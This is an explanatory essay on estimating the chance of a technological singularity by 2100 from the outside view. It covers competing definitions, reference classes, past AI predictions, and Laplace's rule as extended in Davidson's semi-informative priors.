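# Estimating the probability of a technological singularity by 2100 from the outside view

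## What is being estimated, and what an outside view is

A technological singularity is a rapid, technology-driven break with all earlier trends in human affairs. Most authors who use the term expect machines more intelligent than humans to cause it. The word goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, whose colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about technical progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Forecasters' estimates of the probability of such an event before 2100 range from under 1 percent to well over 50 percent.

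Some of that spread reflects real disagreement about the future, and some arises because people use the same or similar words for different events.

### The events that go by the name

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one, and so on. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". It is an event in machine design that could begin in a single laboratory, and the definition doesn't specify how soon or how much the rest of the world would change.

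In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted something larger, the end of the human era. He expected it shortly after the creation of superhuman intelligence, which he placed between 2005 and 2030. He thought this intelligence could come from computers, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain. Any of these routes would do, but without superhuman intelligence, he thought, people would merely get more technical riches than they could absorb. He described the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". This is hard to score as a forecast because, although engineers could check whether a machine designs better machines than they do, there is no agreed test for whether the human era has ended.

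Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three senses of the word. In a loose sense, it covers any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In what he considers the core sense, it means Good's intelligence explosion. In a very strict sense, it means that speed and intelligence go to infinity. The strict sense rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings would take only four years. Chalmers notes that physical limits would keep speed and intelligence finite, although they might still allow machines to go far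 beyond human capacity.

Robin Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, defines a singularity as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends", which in practice means a jump to a much faster rate of economic growth. By that definition, the farming and industrial revolutions were singularities too. Hanson, an economist, argues that machines able to do most important mental tasks as well as people would be enough for the next one, even without superhuman intelligence.

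A growth threshold makes this kind of event easier to check. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson (2021) defined explosive growth as gross world product (the value of everything the world economy produces in a year) growing by 30 percent a year. The world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900 and doubles every 20 to 30 years. At 30 percent, it would double every two to three years. Davidson illustrates the difference with the electrification of Britain and the United States, which took 70 years, from 1880 to 1950, and would have taken seven at ten times the pace. The threshold is still in use. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts it with the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will add less than 2 percent to American output over ten years. Davidson's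 colleague Ajeya Cotra defined a related term, "transformative AI", as AI that drives world growth to roughly 20 to 30 percent a year, so a probability for transformative AI in her sense is a probability about the economy.

An intelligence explosion can occur without explosive economic growth. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues describe AI models that develop more capable models as a possible trigger for an intelligence explosion. They add that the effect on the wider economy depends on people deploying the resulting intelligence throughout it. If factories, laboratories or laws held back that deployment, Good's intelligence explosion could occur while world output continued to grow at an ordinary rate for some time.

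Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. A program that matched a good engineer but cost a hundred times her salary would not count as AGI, even though it would be a major scientific advance.

AGI is a step towards a singularity and should not be confused with the thing itself. The writer Michael Nielsen makes the sequence explicit in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, where he breaks Vinge's idea into three claims: people build computers of at least human intelligence; those computers rapidly and repeatedly raise their own intelligence; and the world changes beyond recognition as a result. Any of these can fail after the one before it has come true. Along this path a singularity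 can be at most as probable as AGI, and it is less probable unless the later steps are certain. (Vinge's biological route avoids AGI altogether, so the ceiling applies only to the path through machines.)

This gap appears in actual forecasts. Chalmers put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half". By human-level he meant at least as intelligent as an average human, which is a lower bar than Davidson's. He separately defined AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and superintelligence, which is as far above that human as the human is above a mouse. He allowed decades to get from human-level AI to the first of these, and decades more to reach superintelligence. If the first human-level system arrived in 2090, his forecast would be correct, but superintelligence might not arrive until the twenty-second century. Davidson puts the probability of AI-driven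 explosive growth this century at at least 10 percent, and the probability that human-level AI arrives in time to cause it at more than 30 percent.

Most published estimates are for AGI or for growth. To get the probability of a singularity in Good's or Vinge's sense, a reader also has to account for the remaining steps. Two forecasters who give the same percentage may be estimating different events, so they may not agree.

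### Inside view and outside view

Forecasters can approach any of these events in two ways. The standard illustration of the difference comes from *Beware the ‘inside view’*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In the 1970s, he assembled a team to write a high-school course on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After meeting every Friday for about a year, the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. Kahneman then asked everyone to write down, privately, how long a finished draft would take. The guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years, clustering around two.

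He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, what had become of similar teams at the same stage. Fox estimated that about 40 percent had never finished. All the finished ones he could recall had taken seven to ten years. He rated this team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own guess, which fell within the same narrow range as everyone else's. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later. By then the Ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

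Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky later named the two ways of forecasting. The team's guesses came from an inside view, in which its members extrapolated from their own plan, their progress and the chapters still to write. Fox's answer came from an outside view, which means forecasting an event from how similar cases turned out, without a model of how this one would come about. Those similar cases are the reference class, here other teams that wrote a curriculum from scratch. The frequency of an outcome in that class is its base rate, here a failure rate of about 40 percent.

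The inside view failed because the early chapters were easier than the later ones and the team wrote them while its commitment was high. The plan also didn't allow for the divorces, illnesses and quarrels with bureaucracies that caused the delay. Each such mishap is unlikely, but a long project will almost certainly run into some of them. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Dan Lovallo traced overly optimistic forecasts in general to this habit of anchoring on plans and scenarios while neglecting the statistics of the past.

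Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's figures and the eight years a fluke, so the story doesn't prove that outside views are accurate. He claims only that, with a properly chosen reference class, the outside view shows roughly where the answer lies and may show that the inside view is far off.

The estimate then depends heavily on the choice of class. In 2003, Lovallo and Kahneman recommended selecting a class of analogous cases, finding the distribution of their outcomes, and placing the case at hand at a suitable point in it, a procedure that *The outside view* reproduces. They conceded that the selection takes "both art and science". Fox could choose a class easily because he knew of several teams that had attempted nearly the same thing. Nobody has comparable records of civilisations at our stage of development that show which ones went through a singularity. A forecaster has to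 use looser analogies, such as earlier predictions about AI, other ambitious research programmes, or earlier accelerations of the world economy, and these have very different base rates.

The alternative is an inside view of AI, and the literature contains many. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would be a human-level AI. Vinge extrapolates the progress of computer hardware. Such arguments may be correct, but like the committee's plan, they list only the steps their proponents can see. The outside view has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a real difference between the present case and all earlier ones.

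### From a yearly chance to a chance by 2100

Base rates often come as a chance per year, whereas the question concerns the whole period to 2100. Let *h* be the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened already. The chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − *h*, of getting through two years (1 − *h*)², and of getting through *n* years (1 − *h*)ⁿ. The chance that it happens at some point in those years is whatever is left:

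P = 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

There are 74 years from 2026 to 2100. The table compares the result with the yearly chance multiplied by 74.

| Chance per year | Multiplied by 74 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.74% | 0.74% |
| 0.1% | 7.4% | 7% |
| 0.5% | 37% | 31% |
| 1% | 74% | 52% |
| 2% | 148% | 78% |

Multiplying the yearly chance by the number of years is accurate enough when the chance is very small. For larger chances, it gives too high a total, which can exceed 100 percent, because it still counts later years in futures where the event has already happened.

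The conversion also works backwards, which is a useful check on intuition. A 10 percent chance by 2100 implies an average yearly chance of about 1 in 700, and a 50 percent chance implies about 1 in 107. Both yearly chances sound small, and few people have a feel for the difference between them, even though its effect by 2100 is large.

In the formula, *h* is constant. If the yearly chance changes, for instance as the number of researchers grows, the forecaster multiplies together a different factor for each year. Someone who thinks the true yearly chance is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1 percent should average the two resulting probabilities for 2100, which gives about 30 percent. Averaging the yearly chances before converting gives about 34 percent, which is slightly too high.

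### Priors and updating

If decades pass and nothing happens, someone who was equally divided between the two figures will start to favour the lower one. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the probability someone holds before taking a specific piece of evidence into account, and updating is revising that probability as the evidence warrants.

Suppose a visitor thinks there is a 50% chance that an unfamiliar pond holds fish. She knows that in a pond with fish, an hour of fishing brings a bite half the time. She fishes for an hour without a bite. Now imagine 100 such ponds. Fifty hold fish, and she would have had a bite at 25 of those. That leaves 75 ponds where she would have had no bite, of which 25 hold fish, so her probability should fall from one half to one third. After two hours without a bite, it should be one fifth, and after three hours, one ninth.

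A more hopeful visitor, who began at 90 percent, would still think after the same three empty hours that the pond slightly more likely than not holds fish (about 53 percent). Neither visitor has made an error. Three hours is little evidence, so their estimates still depend heavily on where they started. Evidence can change any prior except one of exactly zero or 100 percent. Gizmodo reports that Good, a Bayesian, gave the existence of God a small positive probability for this reason, so that he could learn from any new data.

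An outside view is one way to get a prior. Kahneman recommends starting from the base rate and adjusting it. In the committee's case the adjustment was small, raising Fox's 40 percent failure rate slightly because the team was slightly below average. Forecasters disagree about both the base rate for a singularity and how much to adjust it. They have used the fate of earlier predictions, the decades of AI research that did not produce AGI, and the long history of economic growth, along with evidence from markets and the opinions of AI researchers, economists and experienced forecasters.

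## What became of similar predictions

In 2010, "taw", a user of LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, applied the outside view to the singularity by classing belief in it with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, whether good or evil. taw argued that this class is huge and that none of the beliefs in it has come true. Among related classes, taw wrote, beliefs in almost omnipotent beings had also never come true, and predictions that relied on technology nobody was close to building had very rarely succeeded. taw concluded that the probability of a singularity is very low, and challenged readers to find a convincing class in which it is high.

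taw gave no figure, and the record alone doesn't supply one, because nobody has counted the members of the class. Suppose that one such belief in a hundred is true. A run of 100 failures would still occur 37 percent of the time, so 100 failed prophecies could not rule out a 1 percent chance. A run of 1,000 failures would occur about once in 23,000 tries. That would rule it out for practical purposes, provided that the singularity is a typical member of the class. Most of the argument that followed was about that proviso.

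### Classes that reverse the answer

Several readers pointed to the Industrial Revolution, which did bring a new world that people in rich countries now live in. If the reference class is large transformations of human life, it has real members, and another one looks quite possible. taw's class consists of beliefs, so it shows how often prophets are right rather than how often the world changes. Many prophets may have been wrong even though a few transformations that none of them described took place.

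Every attempt at powered heavier-than-air flight failed until the Wright brothers flew in 1903. A forecaster who used those attempts as the reference class would have expected the Wrights to fail too. Any class of attempts at something new has a success rate of zero until the first success, so a forecaster who dismissed predictions on that basis alone would never expect an invention.

Another reader proposed the class of feats that people once thought science would never achieve, such as flying machines, the transmutation of elements and travel to the planets. These all happened, so the class seems to make a singularity likely. But its members are there because they succeeded. An honest list would also include the feats that people called impossible and that remain so, such as perpetual motion. (As someone else in the discussion noted, people reject perpetual motion because physics excludes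 it, and the long list of failed machines has little to do with it.)

taw's opponents had therefore met the challenge easily, perhaps too easily. With a little ingenuity, a forecaster can find a class for almost any answer.

### Reference class tennis

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010), a writer on AI who expects an intelligence explosion, replied to taw by asking why the outside view works when it does. His example was a group of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked about earlier essays, they said they had finished those one day before the deadline too. A forecaster who knows this should predict one day again and ignore the students' explanations of why this time will be different.

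That forecast is sound because the new essay resembles the earlier ones as closely as they resemble each other, and the same habits probably produced all of them. Yudkowsky compares this kind of forecast to drawing another ball from a barrel after many earlier draws. The comparison fits Kahneman's curriculum teams fairly well, but it doesn't fit a group made up of religious prophecies, the invention of farming and self-improving software.

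Yudkowsky argued that when the cases are not clearly of the same kind, the debate becomes "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own. In this debate, taw offered failed prophecies, and Robin Hanson offered the few past occasions when growth jumped to a faster rate. Yudkowsky said that, if he had to play, he would offer the origin of life and the moment when human designers took over from evolution, both of which suggest that business-as-usual forecasts will prove far too conservative. Whatever happens, one of them will be able to say afterwards that the event resembled his class, but none of them can show this in advance.

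Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes and accept vague conclusions, for example that some AI will eventually improve itself very fast. He also objected to people using the outside view to end discussion, as if any further argument about how AI works could only make the estimate worse.

Hanson replied in the comments under Yudkowsky's post that he had spent a great deal of time on Yudkowsky's arguments, and that it was unfair to describe him as wanting to stop collecting evidence. He also rejected the sharp division between inside and outside views. Every forecast, he argued, uses general categories that leave out detail. Outside views use categories close to the surface, whose value is widely known, while inside views use more internal ones, joined by longer chains of inference. He thought the important question was how well grounded the categories are, so he asked what "intelligence"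 and "self-improving" leave out, and how well other people's forecasts using them had turned out.

Yudkowsky proposed removing the labels and listing only the events, to see how much they imply about the future. He thought the inference from agriculture to self-improving AI looks weak on such a list. That seems right, but Hanson's question exposes a weakness in Yudkowsky's own approach. A causal argument with no track record is not obviously safer than a loose analogy, and a prediction that something will happen "eventually" can't be turned into a probability by 2100. Yudkowsky's test is a good way to tell when a base rate should be the final answer, but no reference class proposed for the singularity passes it, including his own.

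### The reference class problem

Philosophers of probability knew this difficulty long before anyone applied it to AI. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn illustrated it with invented figures. Suppose that nine out of ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with consumption benefit from it. Both statistics can be true, but they don't settle whether a doctor should send John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, to live there. Smith also belongs to countless other classes, since every person or event has an unlimited number of properties and each defines a class.

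In the twentieth century, Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Smith, that would be English consumptives, if anyone had followed enough of them. The advice works well for insurers, who can narrow a class from all drivers in a city to those of a certain age with a certain type of car and still have thousands of cases. For a singularity, however, a class narrow enough to be informative has no members.

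Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects every main interpretation of probability, including those that don't define it as a frequency. He recommended treating conditional probabilities as basic. Smith then has one chance of recovery given that he is English and another given that he has consumption, and asking for his chance without stating a condition is an incomplete question. On that view, taw and the readers who cited the Industrial Revolution may both have been right about their own conditional probabilities. A forecaster who has to act still needs to combine those probabilities, and logic alone doesn't determine how to do it.

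In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a stronger conclusion, that human extinction caused by AI has no usable reference class. They place forecasts on a spectrum according to how well past cases predict new ones. Past coin tosses are a highly reliable guide to the next one. Estimates of car accident risk might vary by 20 percent depending on the data chosen, which is good enough for an insurer. Geopolitical events are harder to classify, and they consider extinction from AI much harder still. People have used the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

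They object to using estimates of extinction risk to justify government policy, but they accept the forecasts as an academic exercise. Much of their objection also applies to singularity forecasts, because the first of their two unknowns, whether superintelligent AI will exist, is also the main unknown in most accounts of a singularity.

Defenders of the outside view argue that every event has some precedent. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, gives the example of a Greek exit from the euro. It looked unique in 2015 because no country had ever left the currency, but a forecaster could have treated it as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency. Tetlock extends the argument to events as surprising as the collapse of the Soviet Union. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even those events are far less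 unusual than extinction by AI.

Some forecasters avoid relying on a single analogy by using several reference classes and giving each a weight. Nobody can list all the possible classes, however, so the weights come from the forecaster's judgement. A more modest defence of the outside view, raised in the discussion of taw's argument, is that it is mainly useful for catching people whose detailed arguments have made them overconfident, so they should be compared with other people who also had detailed arguments. Thatrules out most prophecies of a new world but includes forecasts of distant technology, among which forecasts of AI fit best.

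### Dated predictions of human-level AI

One participant in that discussion wanted someone to collect past long-range forecasts about science and technology and record how they turned out, which is difficult. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) examined forecasting exercises that looked at least ten years ahead and found that many forecasts were too imprecise to judge.

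Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 AI predictions from 1950 onwards, which two researchers had compiled for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of these, 95 included a date for AI with roughly human cognitive abilities. Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year named in a statement of 50 percent likelihood, and the median answer from a group of experts. If someone had predicted only a partial AI, or only a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged.

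Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged that these rules involve a good deal of judgement. For example, somebody who expects AI "within thirty years" might mean thirty years from now or any time up to then, and the midpoint of that range is fifteen years earlier.

Experts' predictions often differed by fifty years. The largest cluster of predictions placed the arrival of AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. It included 21 of the 62 predictions labelled expert (34 percent) and 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert (39 percent). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala inferred that experts had shown no special skill and that current predictions probably shared the faults of the failed ones. They had theoretical reasons to expect this, since experts perform well when they get quick feedback, and people who predict when AI will arrive get no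 feedback for decades.

They also tested a popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The data did not support it. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

The comparison with non-experts was a mistake, as Armstrong and Sotala have agreed. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reported in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that the public dataset had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each prediction was justified, in which 62 entries were labelled "expert authority", meaning an appeal to expert intuition without further reasons. The same person could therefore count as an expert in one entry and a non-expert in another,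 as Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and three others did.

Armstrong then divided the predictions again, this time by the kind of person who made them.

| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, and Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse, but people who had chosen to work on general AI expected it much sooner than most other AI researchers did. This is perhaps because they knew more, or because optimists are more likely to choose that work. The cluster appears in every group except "others", although it is much weaker among ordinary AI researchers.

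AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* showed that the inference from the failed predictions also ignores that short predictions can fail sooner. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all three groups of ten-year predictions have failed, but only two groups of twenty-year predictions and one group of thirty-year predictions. Ten-year predictions then make up half the failures but only a third of all predictions, even though people's prediction habits haven't changed. If the failed predictions in the real data resemble the whole collection, the later predictors must have had different habits from the earlier ones, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala concluded.

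The *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes the 65 predictions in AI Impacts' edited version of MIRI's collection, which omits duplicates, survey results and entries that were not about general AI, and adds some missing predictions. Predictions made before 2000 put general AI about as far in the future as those made after. This is some evidence that predictors were not responding to what had happened in AI, though most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so they might be expected to agree. The six from before 1980 were more optimistic, all predicting general AI in less than 30 years.

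The sample is also lopsided. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the history of AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, found that about 70 percent of the edited collection came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. People who volunteer a date in public also seem to predict earlier dates than their colleagues. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, the survey dates were roughly a decade later.

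The same thing may have happened in the early years. The best-known failures come from a handful of optimists, and some are less clear than their reputation suggests. In 1960, Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings or dealing with others face to face. A magazine quoted Marvin Minsky in 1970 as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied having said it. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in which only 27 percent expected machines of adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42 percent expected them to take more than 50 and were still right in 2022.

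The collection contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, which contradicts the familiar story that researchers promised it anew every decade. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow task. Some predicted dates for human-level AI have passed without it, but far fewer than the phrase "always twenty years away" implies.

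### Vinge's window and Kurzweil's dates

Two of the most famous predictions have not yet failed. One is Vinge's, that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. As of October 2026, nearly 22 years of that window have passed without the event, and about four remain. Armstrong's midpoint rule would turn the window into a prediction for 2017, which is 24 years after Vinge wrote and well inside the usual cluster. By that rule the prediction failed nine years ago, though it could still come true within the window Vinge gave.

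Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, expects a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, a judge converses by text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Armstrong and Sotala cite this as a model of a prediction that needs no interpretation. But the result still depends on the test's rules, since a machine that fools a casual judge for five minutes might fail under hours of questioning by an expert. Kurzweil expects the singularity itself in 2045, with new machine intelligence a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. The two dates are three and nineteen years away. If a computer passes the test on time, that will support his judgement about language and machines, but his prediction of a singularity could still fail.

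An older deadline is closer than any of these: Heinz von Foerster's doomsday date of 13 November 2026, which he calculated from population growth.

### What failed dates prove

Simon also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until a computer called Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Concluding from Simon's failure that computers would never win at chess would have been a worse mistake than his, since he was wrong only about the date. Religious predictions of the end of the world have also missed their dates, but the event hasn't followed. Telling the two kinds of prediction apart therefore takes more evidence than a missed date.

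The 15 failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection all failed because no human-level AI had arrived by 2012, so the number of failures adds less than it appears to. If a hundred more people had named dates before 2012, their failures would have added no information about AI, though they would have been a good reason to give those people's next dates little weight.

The absence of AI so far should lower someone's probability of the event more if they had expected it early. Imagine two people in 1960 who both give human-level AI a 50 percent chance by 2100. The first has no idea when it might come and spreads the 50 points evenly over the 140 years. By 2026, she has about 26 of those points left, plus the 50 she gave to no AI by 2100, so her probability should be 26 out of 76, or about 35 percent. The second trusts the optimists, so he puts 45 of his points on the first twenty years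 and spreads the other 5 over the rest. He has only about 3 points left by 2026, so his probability should fall to about 6 percent.

Chalmers's argument that people could eventually simulate a brain implies no particular date, so it loses little credibility when an early predicted date passes without AI. An argument that AI will arrive once computers reach a certain speed loses much more if they reach that speed and AI doesn't arrive.

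Skeptics in the 1960s also had better reasons for doubt than a base rate. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the techniques of the time could not lead to general intelligence, and Muehlhauser judges that he was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. His argument was an inside view about particular methods, so its success is weak evidence about methods that researchers developed later. In 2022 and 2023, most experts underestimated the progress of language models, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI. The earlier failures still count, and they concerned a much larger achievement, but forecasts about AI are not always too optimistic.

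AI Impacts points out that a forecast can reasonably keep human-level AI twenty years away as time passes. Someone who thinks that human-level AI has a constant 3.4 percent chance of arriving each year will always put the even-odds date twenty years ahead, whether in 1960 or 2020. She should, however, start to doubt the 3.4 percent, because at that rate the chance of getting from 1960 to 2026 without human-level AI is only about 10 percent. The chance is 52 percent at a rate of 1 percent a year and 94 percent at 0.1 percent a year. The absence of human-level AI so far therefore favours 1 percent over 3.4 percent by about five to one, but favours 0.1 percent over 1 percent by less than two to one. This leaves the probability by 2100 very uncertain, because rates of 1 percent and 0.1 percent a year lead to very different results.

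## Decades of AI research without success

A forecaster who doesn't know the yearly chance of AGI can average over all the possible rates, such as 1 percent or 0.1 percent, giving more weight to those that better fit the record. The best-known method for this goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who used it to estimate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow.

### Laplace's rule

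If someone knows nothing about the universe except that the sun rose on both of the first two days, the frequency of sunrises is 100 percent, but two sunrises hardly justify certainty about a third. Laplace assumed that every day has the same unknown chance *p* of a sunrise, and that before the first day all values of *p* between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

His rule follows from a simple picture. Throw a marker ball at random onto a line one metre long, and let *p* be its distance in metres from the left end. Then throw more balls at random, and count each one as a success if it lands to the left of the marker, which happens with chance *p*. After *n* of these trials there are *n* + 1 balls on the line, with *n* + 2 gaps between and around them. Someone who knows only the order of the balls should think the next ball equally likely to land in any of the gaps. If *s* trials succeeded, there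 are *s* balls to the left of the marker and so *s* + 1 gaps. The chance that the next trial succeeds is therefore

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

After two sunrises in two days, the formula gives 3/4. This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and then taking the ordinary frequency.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to AI by treating each year of research as a trial and AGI as a success. AI researchers usually date their field from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by the end of 2020 they had been through 64 trials without a success. The rule puts the chance for 2021 at 1/66. If that year fails too, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. For AGI to stay away until the end of 2036, all sixteen years have to fail:

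65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

Nearly all the terms cancel, which leaves an 80 percent chance of no AGI and a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036. In general, after *N* failures the chance of a success within the next *T* trials is *T* / (*N* + 1 + *T*). This is one half when *T* is *N* + 1, so the rule amounts to expecting a run of failures to continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

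### Why the rule fails for AI

Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* compares this reasoning to seeing a month-old building and guessing that it will stand for another month. Someone who knows how long buildings usually last should expect it to stand far longer. The reasoning works only when the main thing a forecaster knows is how long something has lasted so far.

For AI, the rule's problem is clearest at the start. At the end of 1956 there had been no trials, so the rule gave AGI a 1/2 chance of arriving in 1957 and a 10/11 chance (91 percent) of arriving within ten years. Even Herbert Simon, one of the great optimists of the period, allowed twenty years. The rule would have given the same forecast for any goal, including Davidson's examples of building a ladder to the moon and touching a goat.

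This early optimism also affects the later forecasts. Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it hasn't arrived yet, but a sensible person in 1956 already knew that very ambitious research projects rarely succeed right away.

The results also depend on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. Lengthening trials from one year to two lowers the chance of AGI in the first ten years from 91 to 83 percent, and shortening them to one month raises it to 99 percent. The forecast for 2020 to 2036 stays close to 20 percent for all three lengths. But it rises to 71 percent if a trial is a year of work by one researcher, because the number of researchers has grown so much. The chance of AGI by 2036 also depends on when the count starts, ranging from 7 percent for a start in 1800 to 43 percent for a start in 2000.

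### A lower chance on the first trial

Davidson kept the form of the rule and replaced the 2 with a number, *m*, that the forecaster chooses. After *N* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (*N* + *m*)

Before anyone has tried, *N* is zero and the chance is 1/*m*, which Davidson calls the first-trial probability. Laplace's rule is the special case in which *m* is 2. If *m* is 100, the chance was 1/100 for 1957 and 1/164 for 2021. That makes the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020, 9 percent instead of the 20 percent that Laplace's rule gives.

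The forecaster now starts with one imaginary success and *m* − 1 imaginary failures. Davidson calls this a semi-informative prior because it includes some knowledge of how hard the task is but none about how AI works. Changing the length of a trial is no longer a problem, because a forecaster who switches from years to months can choose a smaller first-trial probability to match.

This calculation uses beta distributions, a standard family of curves for an unknown probability. Laplace's curve is flat, while Davidson's is proportional to (1 − *p*) raised to the power *m* − 2, so it is concentrated near zero when *m* is large. If *m* is 300, there is a 50 percent probability that the yearly chance is below about 0.23 percent. Each failure changes the curve in the same way as raising *m* by one.

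The second parameter of a beta distribution, which Davidson calls the number of virtual successes and usually sets to 1, controls how quickly a forecaster revises her estimate. Suppose she starts with a 1/100 chance of success per trial and then sees fifty failures. Her estimate falls to 1/150 with 1 virtual success, to 1/600 with 0.1, and to 1/105 with 10. Davidson considers 1/600 an overreaction, since fifty failures are not very surprising when each trial has a 1/100 chance of success, and he considers 1/105 too small a change. He accepts between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes. The choice has little effect on forecasts for 2036, but with a first-trial probability of 1/100, lowering the number from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of AGI by 2100 from 33 to 23 percent.

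Under the formula, a long run of failures sharply lowers high initial estimates but barely changes low ones. The 64 years of failure to 2020 cut the chance of success in the next year from 1/2 to 1/66 if *m* is 2, but only from 1/1,000 to 1/1,064 if *m* is 1,000. Davidson found that the record to 2020 tends to keep the chance of AGI by 2036 below 15 percent but can't by itself justify a figure under 5 percent. A forecaster who goes lower based on this record alone must have thought, before research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

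This makes *m* the most important input by far. A first-trial probability of 1/*m* implies even odds of success within the first *m* − 1 years. If *m* is 300, someone forecasting in 1956 would have given even odds of success by 2255.

### Four reference classes

Davidson looked at four reference classes to choose *m*. He used most of them only to set limits on *m*, because he thought none was similar enough to AGI to determine it. The table gives the limits from his summary and the corresponding chance of AGI by 2100, as seen from the end of 2020.

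| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2100 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1/1,000 | At least 7% | Most |
| Technology that transforms work and society | At most 1/100 | At most 33% | Some |
| Other exciting technologies that scientists are working towards | At most about 1/100 | At most 33% | Little |
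| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 25% | Least |

For ambitious technologies, he cites what scientists achieved in a few decades of the twentieth century. In 1930 physicists didn't know about the strong nuclear force, and by 1951 engineers had built a nuclear power plant. In 1900 doctors had only primitive treatments for infection, and by 1962 most of today's classes of antibiotics were on the market. His full report lists eleven such advances, with a median completion time of 75 years. He concludes that we should give a serious field at least a 5 percent chance of reaching its central goal in its first fifty years.

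Davidson admits that the list contains only successes. A complete list would include commercial fusion power, which physicists have pursued since the 1950s. He tries to correct for this by using 1/300, which implies a 25 percent chance within a century, as a conservative estimate for the class and 1/50 as an optimistic one. The correction is a guess, because nobody has compiled a list of comparable goals that scientists failed to reach. Without such a list, the class he relies on most supports little more than the claim that the chance isn't tiny.

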